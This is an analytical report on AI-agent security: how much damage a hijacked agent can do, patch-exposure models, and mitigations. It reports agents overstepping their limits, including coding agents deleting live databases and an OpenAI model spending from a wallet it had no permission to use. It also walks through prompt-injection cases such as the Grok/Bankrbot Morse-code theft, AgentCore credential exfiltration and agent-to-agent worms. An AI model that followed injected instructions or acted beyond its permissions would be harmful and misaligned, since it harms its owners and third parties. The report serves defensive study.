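Some attacks on agents will succeed before a fix arrives, so it matters how much damage attackers can do in the meantime and how much of it is permanent.

### What the attacker no longer has to do

An intruder who breaks into a company's network usually starts with limited rights on one machine. Before doing serious damage, the intruder has to find passwords or keys, gain administrator rights, reach other machines and work out where the valuable data is. Each step takes time and may set off an alarm.

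A hijacked agent can spare the attacker most of this work, because it already has its owner's credentials and the tools to use them. Its actions may also look normal, because it routinely reads files and sends messages. However, someone who attacks by prompt injection may not know what the agent can access.

An agent's permissions can be broader than its owner realises. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running companies' agents. A prompt injection made one publicly accessible agent fetch its own temporary cloud credentials and send them to Zenity's researchers. By default, those credentials gave read, write and delete access to every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations and alter other agents' stored memories.

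Criminals have also used their victims' own AI tools in attacks. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant investigated an attack involving QUIETVAULT, a program that steals login details. The program searched each infected machine for AI command-line tools. If it found any, it prompted them to locate configuration files and then collected developers' keys. CrowdStrike (2026) counts more than 90 organisations where attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools, though the count does not measure those organisations' losses.

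### How fast ordinary intrusions move

In ordinary intrusions, the criminal group that breaks into a victim's system may pass its access to a partner, often a ransomware gang, which encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. According to Kutscher, Mandiant's median time from break-in to handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The drop is largely because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the original infection, instead of selling its access on criminal forums as it used to. The partner may not use the access for some time. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which the ransomware gang began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection and went on to destroy the victim's backups.

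Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. If the median covers all of them, about 4.5% of investigations involved a hand-off of 22 seconds or less. In its summary, Mandiant says only that a hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds.

Breakout time, CrowdStrike's term for the time between an intruder's first access and reaching another system, is a better measure of the intruder's progress. For criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that in one intrusion attackers began taking data within four minutes.

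| Interval in ordinary intrusions, 2025 | Time |
|---|---|
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) |
| First access to the start of data theft | Within 4 minutes (one case) |
| First access to a second system | 29 minutes (average) |
| Infection to the ransomware gang's first hands-on activity | About 70 minutes (one case) |
| First access to discovery by the victim | About 9 days |
| First access to a warning from an outsider | 25 days (median) |

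Intruders evidently act much faster than victims detect them, but the table exaggerates the gap. The slow discoveries include espionage intrusions, which lasted a median of 122 days because the spies took care to stay hidden, whereas ransomware gangs tell their victims about the attack.

Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for hijacked agents. Breakout time may not apply to them, because an agent that already has keys to other systems doesn't need to break out. In the worst case, a hijacked agent can do harm in the time it takes to make one request.

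### Which harms can be undone

| Harm | How to undo it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Restore a separate backup | When the last copy is gone |
| Leaked keys and passwords | Cancel and replace them | When an attacker has used them |
| Leaked personal data | Nothing retrieves it | Immediately |
| Bank payment | Stop it, or ask the receiving bank to return it | Often when the recipient has moved the money on |
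| Cryptocurrency transfer | Persuade or force the recipient to return it | Usually once the network has recorded it |
| Physical damage | Repair or replace what is broken | Immediately, for injuries and unique objects |

A leaked key is the easiest of these to deal with if the owner replaces it before a thief uses it. Replacing it later does not undo what the thief has already done. Kutscher describes attackers who stole keys from software suppliers, used them to enter the systems of those suppliers' customers and took data on a large scale. Replacing the keys would not have removed the thieves' copies of that data.

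A leak of personal data is harder to undo than a leaked password because people often can't change personal details such as their medical history. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions mistakes by agents in real use that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

The best time to stop a bank payment is before the money leaves. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes an alleged fraud against a New York investment bank in October 2024, in which criminals sought about $2.85 million. An employee authorised a wire transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. The criminals had deceived a person, not an agent, but the same check could catch an agent's payment. Once a payment has gone through, there is no guaranteed period for recalling it. Recovery depends on whether the receiving bank cooperates and whether the money is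 still there.

Cryptocurrency networks have no staff who can reverse a payment. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading agent accidentally sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A stolen payment would be just as hard to reverse.

There seems to be no documented case of a hijacked agent causing physical damage, although some agents may be able to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a group of actions in which agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Those actions may have been simulated. If they were real, an attacker who gained control of such an agent could start a fire, and patching the agent afterward would not undo the damage.

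### Deletions by coding agents

Coding agents have accidentally deleted live company data several times. These incidents were not attacks, but they show how fast an agent with broad permissions can do damage and what recovery depends on.

The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. It used a key that also worked on the live system and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the command, a single web request containing the key and the volume's ID.

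Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the same request erased both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

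Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs.

PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether an agent deleted that volume.

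Danilchenko, in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, counts four such deletions in ten months. In one, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a programming tools company, deleted a company founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is meant to change the live system. Four publicised cases are weak evidence of how common these accidents are, because other companies may have kept theirs quiet.

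Agents may also use credentials that their owners never meant them to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app in June. When it could not get free tokens to test the app, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were nearly worthless and no attacker was involved, but an owner who lists only the permissions an agent was given may underestimate what it can do.

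Recovery is likely to be harder after an attack than after an accident, because attackers seek out backups. In one intrusion that Help Net Security describes, attackers took over the servers that managed a company's backups, then wiped dozens of local backups and millions of backup objects in cloud storage. An agent with access to the backup system would make this easier.

A 48-hour window would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the outage quickly. It would help much less against an attacker who quietly deleted the old backups, waited three days and then deleted the live data.

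### A theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026 an attacker used two agents to steal cryptocurrency. One was Grok, which answers questions in public on the social network X. The other was Bankrbot, which transfers cryptocurrency when users ask it to in a post. Bankr, the service behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack as follows:

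1. The attacker found, in Grok's wallet, a membership token that gave the wallet wider transfer privileges. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had put it there as a gift.
2. The attacker posted a message on X in Morse code. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot.
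3. Grok's public reply contained a plain English instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the transferred tokens at $150,000–$200,000. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so there is little doubt that it happened. How Grok was deceived is less certain because the original message has been deleted.

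The attacker quickly moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer. Bankr later announced that 80% of the funds had been returned. But a group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details, BeInCrypto reported. If so, an attacker who stayed anonymous might have kept everything.

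An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one model could not pass malicious instructions to another. CryptoSlate reports that the developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent. They added a stronger version after the theft. The new block could protect all of Bankr's users at once, but it could not recover tokens that the attacker had already sold.

Two months earlier, Stein had cited similar cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The known losses are still small by the standards of cybercrime, and there is too little public information to tell how often such thefts happen.

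Agents may also help remove their own spending limits. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. No real users lost money in these tests.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

In normal use, agents seldom do anything that can't be undone. The best evidence is a February 2026 study by Anthropic, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, that agents made through its public API. Claude read each call along with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged how risky the action was, whether a person was involved and whether it could be undone.

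| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% |
| The action was irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. An agent also takes many actions in the course of a job. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would do at least one irreversible thing about 55% of the time:

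1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The true share is probably lower for most agents, because irreversible actions are likely concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as writing to customers.

The study covers only one provider's models, and nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can often reverse mistakes. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always correct when it classified actions as having no human involvement, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. The researchers also could not tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations.

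It is especially hard to judge from a tool call whether an action can be undone, because that depends on things outside the conversation. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would have been easy to undo if the backups had been stored somewhere else.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research measured whole Claude Code sessions instead. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. Long unattended sessions give an attacker more opportunities, but the PocketOS deletion took only about a fifth as long as a typical turn.

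Users also require manual approval less often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying attention. But interrupting can prevent harm only if the user sees the problem before the action is complete.

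Newer figures suggest that people now check less than the 73% figure implies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Such work is more likely than writing code to affect a live system.

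Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Users may be approving requests without examining them closely, though the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Since August, an automated check has replaced individual approvals by default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans.

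Stein's data extend beyond one provider, covering 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, which Stein sorted by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show what agents did with the tools, and tools that change something include those for routine file editing. More agents are probably equipped to take irreversible actions, but the figures don't show that such actions have become more common.

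### Why normal use is a poor guide to an attack

The 0.8% describes actions that agents took while working for their users, whereas in an attack the attacker chooses the actions. If an agent performs 1,000 actions a month for a small business, and the only irreversible ones are eight payments to suppliers, its rate is 0.8%. An attacker who hijacks it will ignore the other 992 and try to make a payment straight away.

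Making fewer payments in normal use would not make this agent safer, because one large payment is enough to do the harm. The same 0.8% could also describe an agent that occasionally emails customers and one that occasionally moves millions of dollars. The harm an attack can do depends on the worst action the agent's permissions allow and whether anyone has to approve it first.

Even a list of current permissions can be out of date by the time of the attack. If BeInCrypto's account is right, Grok's wallet could not make the harmful transfer until the attacker gave it the membership token.

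A more useful survey would record the largest irreversible loss each agent in use could cause without anyone's approval, and how long that would take. Providers could collect some of this information before an attack from the tools and permissions their customers set up.

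## Calculating when a fix arrives in time

How long attackers can use a flaw depends mainly on when attacks start, when a fix comes out and how fast people install it. A small model can combine the three:

- A is the day on which attacks start.
- R is the day on which the maker releases the fix.
- h is the half-life of the unpatched systems, the number of days in which half of those still unpatched get the fix.

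Every system is vulnerable until day R. After that, the share still unpatched on day t is 2^(−(t − R)/h). If the half-life h is 10 days, half the systems are still unpatched 10 days after day R, and a quarter are after 20 days.

Mean exposure is the average number of days a system spends unpatched after attacks have started. If attacks come first, every system is exposed for the R − A days before the release and then until its owner installs the fix. That wait averages h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44h, because some owners take several half-lives:

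mean exposure = (R − A) + h ÷ ln 2.

If the fix comes first, only a share 2^(−(A − R)/h) of the systems is still unpatched when attacks begin. The model assumes that these wait another h ÷ ln 2 days on average, however long they have waited already. The other systems have no exposure, so

mean exposure = (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−(A − R)/h).

The table uses R = 0 and three installation speeds. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median time to fix known exploited flaws in ordinary software. The 4-day figure is roughly the half-life implied by the 2009 finding that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days.

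| Attacks start | Half-life of 43 days | Half-life of 4 days | Instant installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the fix | 69 days | 13 days | 7 days |
| 1 day after the fix | 61 days | 5 days | 0 |
| 4 days after the fix, as with PaperCut | 58 days | 3 days | 0 |

When installation is slowest, exposure is similar whether attackers start a week before the fix or a day after it. Installation accounts for 62 of the 69 days in the first row, and halving the half-life would remove 31 of them. If users of self-hosted agents patch as slowly as Verizon's organisations, slow installation is therefore the main source of exposure for those agents. With instant installation, the remaining 7 days all fall before the release, so only a faster fix could remove them.

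### Why 43 days is only a stand-in

Verizon's 43-day figure is probably a median over completed fixes, not a half-life. A 43-day half-life would leave 64% of systems unpatched after 28 days and 0.3% after a year, but Qualys's survival curve for 2024–25 shows 35% and 9%. Patching therefore starts faster than the half-life model assumes and then nearly stops.

The two errors largely cancel in the total. The area under Qualys's measured curve for 2024–25 is roughly 70 unpatched days per machine in the first year, compared with 62 in the model. But if the last 9% of machines never get the fix, they add as many as 33 days to the average in each later year, while the model adds almost none.

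Qualys also provides data for a direct check on the first formula. For Follina, the flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, attacks began 30 days before disclosure and the average fix came 55 days after it, so mean exposure was 85 days. The formula works for any pattern of installation if the measured average replaces h ÷ ln 2. Estimating that average from a median is less reliable. Half of the Follina fixes were in place by day 23, and h ÷ ln 2 would then give an average of 33 days instead of the measured 55.

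The second formula is more sensitive to the shape of the curve. The WebLogic flaw had a median time to fix of 125 days, an average of 242, and no known attack until day 71. With a half-life of 125 days, the formula gives a mean exposure of 122 days. The true mean must be at least 171 days if all three counts start from disclosure, because at most 71 of the average 242 days can come before the first attack. The model underestimates exposure when some machines stay unpatched long after most are fixed.

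### When a patch protects only agents not yet attacked

Exposure measures opportunity, not damage. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for normal use. It then takes 0.8 irreversible actions an hour, so the first is expected after

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 hours, or 75 minutes.

A defender who always stopped a misbehaving agent within 10 minutes would usually be in time, because the agent has only about a 13% chance of taking an irreversible action by then. But an attacker who chooses the agent's actions can make the first one irreversible, and at this pace each action takes 36 seconds. Even an attacker who needs 20 actions to find out what the agent can do would finish in about 12 minutes.

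Four times determine whether a patch can help a particular agent:

- a is the moment the attacker takes control.
- p is the moment the owner installs the patch.
- d is how long after a the attacker does irreversible harm.
- c is how long after a the defenders shut the attacker out, by stopping the agent and cancelling its keys.

The agent escapes irreversible harm if p < a, because the attack then fails, or if c < d, because the defenders act in time. A patch installed after the attack is not enough to meet the second condition, because it leaves stolen keys and altered memory in place. If d < c, the patch protects only agents that nobody has yet attacked.

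For a hijacked agent that can make payments, d may be under a minute. Victims of ordinary intrusions who discovered the intruder themselves took about nine days to do so. Defenders of agents may be faster, but they would need an automatic response to act in time.

The condition also makes it possible to estimate how many agents suffer harm. Let λ be the daily rate at which attackers reach an unpatched agent, and suppose that harm follows at once. If attacks start before the fix,

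share harmed = 1 − e^(−λ(R − A)) × 1 ÷ (1 + λh ÷ ln 2).

The exponential term is the chance of reaching the release unharmed. The last fraction is the chance that the patch then arrives before an attacker does. In the next table, attacks start 7 days before the fix.

| Daily rate of attack on each unpatched agent | Harmed, half-life of 43 days | Harmed, instant installation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
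| 1% | 42% | 7% |
| 10% | 93% | 50% |

Mean exposure is the same in every row, but the harm differs. When attacks are rare, faster installation prevents most of the damage. When they are frequent, half the agents suffer harm before a fix is released, so the days before release matter much more than their share of the exposure. Real attack rates also change over time. They may surge when somebody publishes an exploit, and a self-spreading attack increases its own rate.

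### Slammer and the speed of containment

A worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, is the clearest case of an attack too fast for patching. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

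The same researchers' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) counts at least 75,000 infected machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or little more than two minutes at the initial speed. In practice the worm's spread slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the networks. Many sites began filtering that traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Slammer did not try to steal or destroy data, but the congestion disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

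The fix protected everyone who had installed it by 24 January, but installing it after the outbreak began was almost useless as protection. If the number of unpatched systems halved every 43 days, about 5% would still have been unpatched after six months, which is enough for a worm to spread.

How quickly would defenders have to react to contain a worm? Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, studied this using a standard model of infectious disease. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β is the rate at which each infected machine reaches others, then

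di/dt = βi(1 − i).

Infection grows exponentially at first and slows when few uninfected machines remain. For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, the initial growth rate β is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, multiplied by the share of all 2³² addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Early on, each copy of Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 addresses per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, this gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

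Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm like Code Red, which had infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. They counted a defence as successful if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. Blocking messages from machines known to be infected worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, because each newly infected machine had to be blocked separately. Blocking messages that contained the worm's code gave defenders 2 hours to react, because one description of the code covered every copy. Against a worm that tried addresses 100 times as fast, defenders blocking the code had to react within about 2 minutes.

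These limits assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 best-connected network operators filtered traffic. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still reached 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the operators reacted, because it spread along the few paths they did not cover. Patching was even slower than filtering. It took 16 days for most machines to get the fix for Code Red, and the researchers judged that writing and testing an update alone usually takes days.

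### Attacks that spread between agents

Agents can pass on an attack written in ordinary language because they read text that other agents write. Researchers have shown this only in controlled tests. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran one such attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in about 46% on the first attempt. Infected agents could infect others in chains of up to five hops, the most the researchers tested.

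They then modelled an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle of interaction. Suppose each contact passes on the infection with probability q, each agent has k contacts, and defenders clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle. Early in an outbreak, each cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by (1 + kq)(1 − γ). The outbreak shrinks only if this is below 1, which requires

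γ > kq ÷ (1 + kq).

With k = 5 and q = 0.63, defenders would have to clean more than 76% of infected agents every cycle. In the model, cleaning half of them still left 37–58% of all agents infected in the long run, depending on which AI model the agents used. The strictest written security rules cut the attack success rate in tests from 65% to 37%, but defenders would still have to clean about 65% of infected agents every cycle.

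Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a cleaned agent can immediately catch the infection again. A patch that blocked the attack would change the result, because infected agents would have fewer agents to infect as the patch spread. If defenders also cleaned half the infected agents each cycle, the outbreak would start to shrink once about 68% of agents had the patch. Reaching that level takes 71 days if the unpatched share halves every 43 days, and about 7 days if it halves every 4.

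Whether either is fast enough depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify. With the most susceptible of the five models and little cleaning, the outbreak approached its peak in seven or eight cycles. If a cycle lasts a day and patching has a 43-day half-life, only about 12% of agents would have the patch by then. The five contacts per cycle are also an assumption. With one contact per cycle and half the infected agents cleaned each cycle, the outbreak died out.

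*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a slower kind of spread, between personal assistants that cannot contact each other but whose users exchange ordinary documents. An infected assistant can put the malicious text into a document that another assistant later reads. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants and travelled up to eight hops. In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside service that restored the text whenever an assistant sent it a document. Without this service, the text tended to degrade as assistants summarised and reworded it.

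Such an attack has to wait for people to share files, so it cannot double every few seconds, and a provider might have hours or days to respond. Rewording may also make the attack harder to block. *Internet Quarantine* warns that if every copy of a worm looked different, filtering its content would work no better than listing infected machines one by one. A filter for agents would therefore have to recognise the meaning of an attack, not just its wording.

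### Faster discovery or faster installation

The exposure formula takes one flaw at a time, but AI may also change how many flaws there are to patch. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled both discovery and installation for ordinary software. They assumed that the number of new flaws found in week t is

C × t^(−α),

where C is the initial rate of discovery and α shows how quickly the search dries up. If α is greater than 1, the total approaches a limit. If it is less than 1, discoveries slow down but the total keeps growing.

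With their parameters, the number of flaws found grows very differently for two kinds of search. For a simple automated method that feeds random inputs to a program, α is about 3 and the total levels off at about 43 flaws. For a group of human bounty hunters, α is about 0.4. They start far more slowly but find about 97 flaws in the first year and more than 400 within ten years.

Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools which are only faster help defenders, who can use them to remove the discoverable flaws before release. More inventive tools may do harm by finding new flaws long after people have installed the software, and each new flaw starts another race to patch. Their model doesn't show which kind of tool modern AI is. Mozilla's experience suggests the more inventive kind, since a newer AI model found over ten times as many Firefox flaws as its predecessor.

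Lohn and Jackson modeled patch installation with the same kind of curve as the exposure formula, using a half-life of about 100 days. They combined it with estimates of how long it takes to write a patch and an exploit. About 22% of flaws are disclosed before a patch exists. For these flaws, the share of systems that are both unpatched and exploitable peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

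A companion policy brief, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), compares possible improvements:

| Change | Effect on the exploitable share of systems |
|---|---|
| People install patches five times as fast | Peak falls by about 25% |
| Makers write patches instantly | Peak falls by about 13% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% higher on day 100 |
| Makers and attackers both write instantly | 30% higher on day 100 |

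The brief also says that installing patches five times faster would reduce exposure on day 100 "by 400 percent", but exposure cannot fall by more than 100%. Recalculating from the equations gives a reduction of about three-quarters, which is still far more than writing patches instantly would achieve.

The last row is the most relevant to AI. If AI speeds up both sides equally, defenders end up worse off, because attackers can use an exploit as soon as it is finished, while defenders still have to get the patch installed. This result depends on slow installation, because if defenders could write patches instantly and every system installed them on release, attackers would have nothing to exploit.

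The model assumes that an instantly written patch is correct, but when PatchBench's best agent wrote patches that stopped the original exploit, about four in ten were still wrong. The model also counts time only from disclosure, so it leaves out earlier attacks, which faster installation cannot stop. Despite these weaknesses, it implies, like the exposure formula, that installation is usually the best stage to speed up.

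### Three worked cases

A hosted agent has a flaw in its framework. Attackers start using it 7 days before the provider has a fix, and the provider then updates half of the remaining copies every 6 hours, watching for faults. Mean exposure is

7 + 0.25 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 7.4 days.

Almost all of this exposure comes before the release, so it depends mainly on how soon the provider notices the attacks and writes a working fix. If that took 30 days, mean exposure would be just over 30 days, however well the provider distributed its updates.

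For a self-hosted agent, Langflow supplies real dates. The first recorded attempt came on 18 March 2026 and the maintainers announced a working release on 13 April, 26 days later. Nobody has measured how fast users installed it. With a 43-day half-life, mean exposure is

26 + 43 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 88 days.

With automatic updates and a half-life of 4 days, the 88-day figure would fall to about 32 days. It therefore depends mainly on the assumption that people update agents as slowly as organisations update other software. Hobbyists might update faster or never. The calculation also counts every copy as exposed from the first attempt, although few attackers were active at first and they could not reach some copies.

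Prompt injection does not fit the formula well because no release on day R removes the weakness. If R is the day of a complete fix and that fix never comes, mean exposure has no limit. The formula is more useful for one known attack at a time. Suppose attackers develop a new working injection every 30 days and a provider blocks each one for all users after 2 days. The agent is then exposed to an unblocked injection for about 24 days a year. If a new injection appears every 2 days, the agent is always exposed.

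That calculation assumes that a fix blocks every attack, but OpenAI's training only reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from more than 95% to less than 10%. If 10% still succeeded and attackers kept trying as often, they would succeed about as many times in a year as they previously did in 38 days. The total could be smaller if attackers gave up on an attack that now usually fails, or larger if they improved it.

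## Protection that does not wait for a patch

While a flaw is still open, defenders can make it harder to reach and limit what an attacker gains by using it.

| Measure | What it slows or limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules | Attacks reaching the flaw | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | What an attacker can do after getting in | More set-up, and tasks that stop for lack of permission |
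| Remote suspension | Further harm once someone notices an attack | All work stops |
| Separating instructions from data | Injected text turning into actions | The agent completes fewer tasks |
| Delays, limits and approvals | Irreversible actions | Slower work and more interruptions |
| Separate backups | Permanent loss of data | Storage and practice |

### Blocking rules

The operator of a web application firewall can block a known attack for all its customers at once, without them installing anything. Cloudflare (2025) switched on rules against React2Shell, the web-framework flaw, the day before it was disclosed, and saw no attempts to exploit it before then. Cloudflare (2026) also had rules in place before PHP2Shell was disclosed. Those rules also inspect the server's replies to stop exposed data from reaching an attacker.

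Both flaws were in ordinary web software, but the method also works for agent software that runs on a server. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) lists a rule against a critical flaw in a server for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. Langflow's users could have blocked the vulnerable address during the 27 days before a working fix came out. They would have lost public flows, but this would also have stopped the later attacks through that address. A firewall in front of the machine would not have stopped the OpenClaw attack, because the victim's browser made the connection.

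Rules recognise an attack by its form, which attackers can change. Vercel, the company that maintains the Next.js framework, offered $50,000 for each new way of getting a React2Shell attack past its firewall. According to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, it paid $1 million for 20 of them. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) describes 20 firewall updates in 48 hours and more than 6 million blocked attempts. Nobody knows how many of those attempts would have succeeded. Vercel also had a second defence on the servers, and it cites data from that defence as evidence that very little got through.

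Few flaws get this much attention. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* describes a study by the security company Miggo in which 52% of more than 360 known flaws got past leading firewalls. Vendors took an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific flaw, which is far too slow to stop a campaign like the one against PaperCut.

Emergency rules can also do damage. In December 2025, Cloudflare began raising the limit on how much of each request it inspects, so that its React2Shell rules would miss fewer attacks. An internal testing tool could not handle the higher limit, so engineers turned it off, which triggered an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. The higher limit also made existing rules block many more legitimate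 requests, and Cloudflare gave up applying it automatically to every customer.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Attackers who got in through React2Shell collected identity tokens and tried to take keys to AI services, according to Microsoft's *defending against the CVE 2025 55182 react2shell vulnerability in react server components* (2025). Installing the patch does not cancel stolen keys, but keys with an expiry date eventually stop working. A thief who copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for an average of 45 days if it lasts 90 days, or 30 minutes if it lasts an hour.

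Long-lived access contributed to a breach of Vercel itself. Trend Micro reports that malware infected an employee of the AI company Context.ai in about February 2026. The attacker later stole tokens that let Context.ai act in its users' accounts, including one for a Vercel employee's account. Vercel disclosed the breach about two months after the infection. Such intrusions rarely set off alarms because the attacker uses permissions the victim granted.

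Making keys expire does little to stop a thief who acts within a minute, or an attacker who still controls the agent and can get a new key whenever the old one expires. Limiting what each key can access matters more. The credentials that Zenity's researchers took from AgentCore were temporary but gave far too much access, and the key that the PocketOS agent used should not have worked on the live system at all.

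The main drawback of narrow permissions is the work of deciding what each task needs. An agent with too few permissions stops halfway through its task. People also hesitate to cancel a key that several programs share, because doing so breaks all of them. Giving each agent its own key avoids this.

### Remote suspension

The provider of a hosted agent can switch off the agent, or one of its tools, for every user. This works even when nobody yet understands the attack. But somebody first has to notice the problem and decide to act, which can take up most of the time between the start of the attack and the shutdown.

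*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) describes an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026. After the break-in, the attackers' agents worked independently. Defenders detected the attack in 19 minutes, but their response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. A system that suspended the affected accounts on detection might have saved most of that time. It would also have stopped legitimate work at every false alarm, and an attacker could set off false alarms on purpose.

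Suspension is harder for self-hosted agents. The company that serves the model can refuse an agent's requests, but the user may move the agent to another model. The framework's maintainers cannot stop a user's copy unless they built in a remote shutdown feature, and anyone who took control of that feature could disable every user's agent.

A switch also needs testing in the conditions where people will use it. The Cloudflare engineers turned off their testing tool with an established emergency switch that nobody had ever used on that type of rule.

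### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

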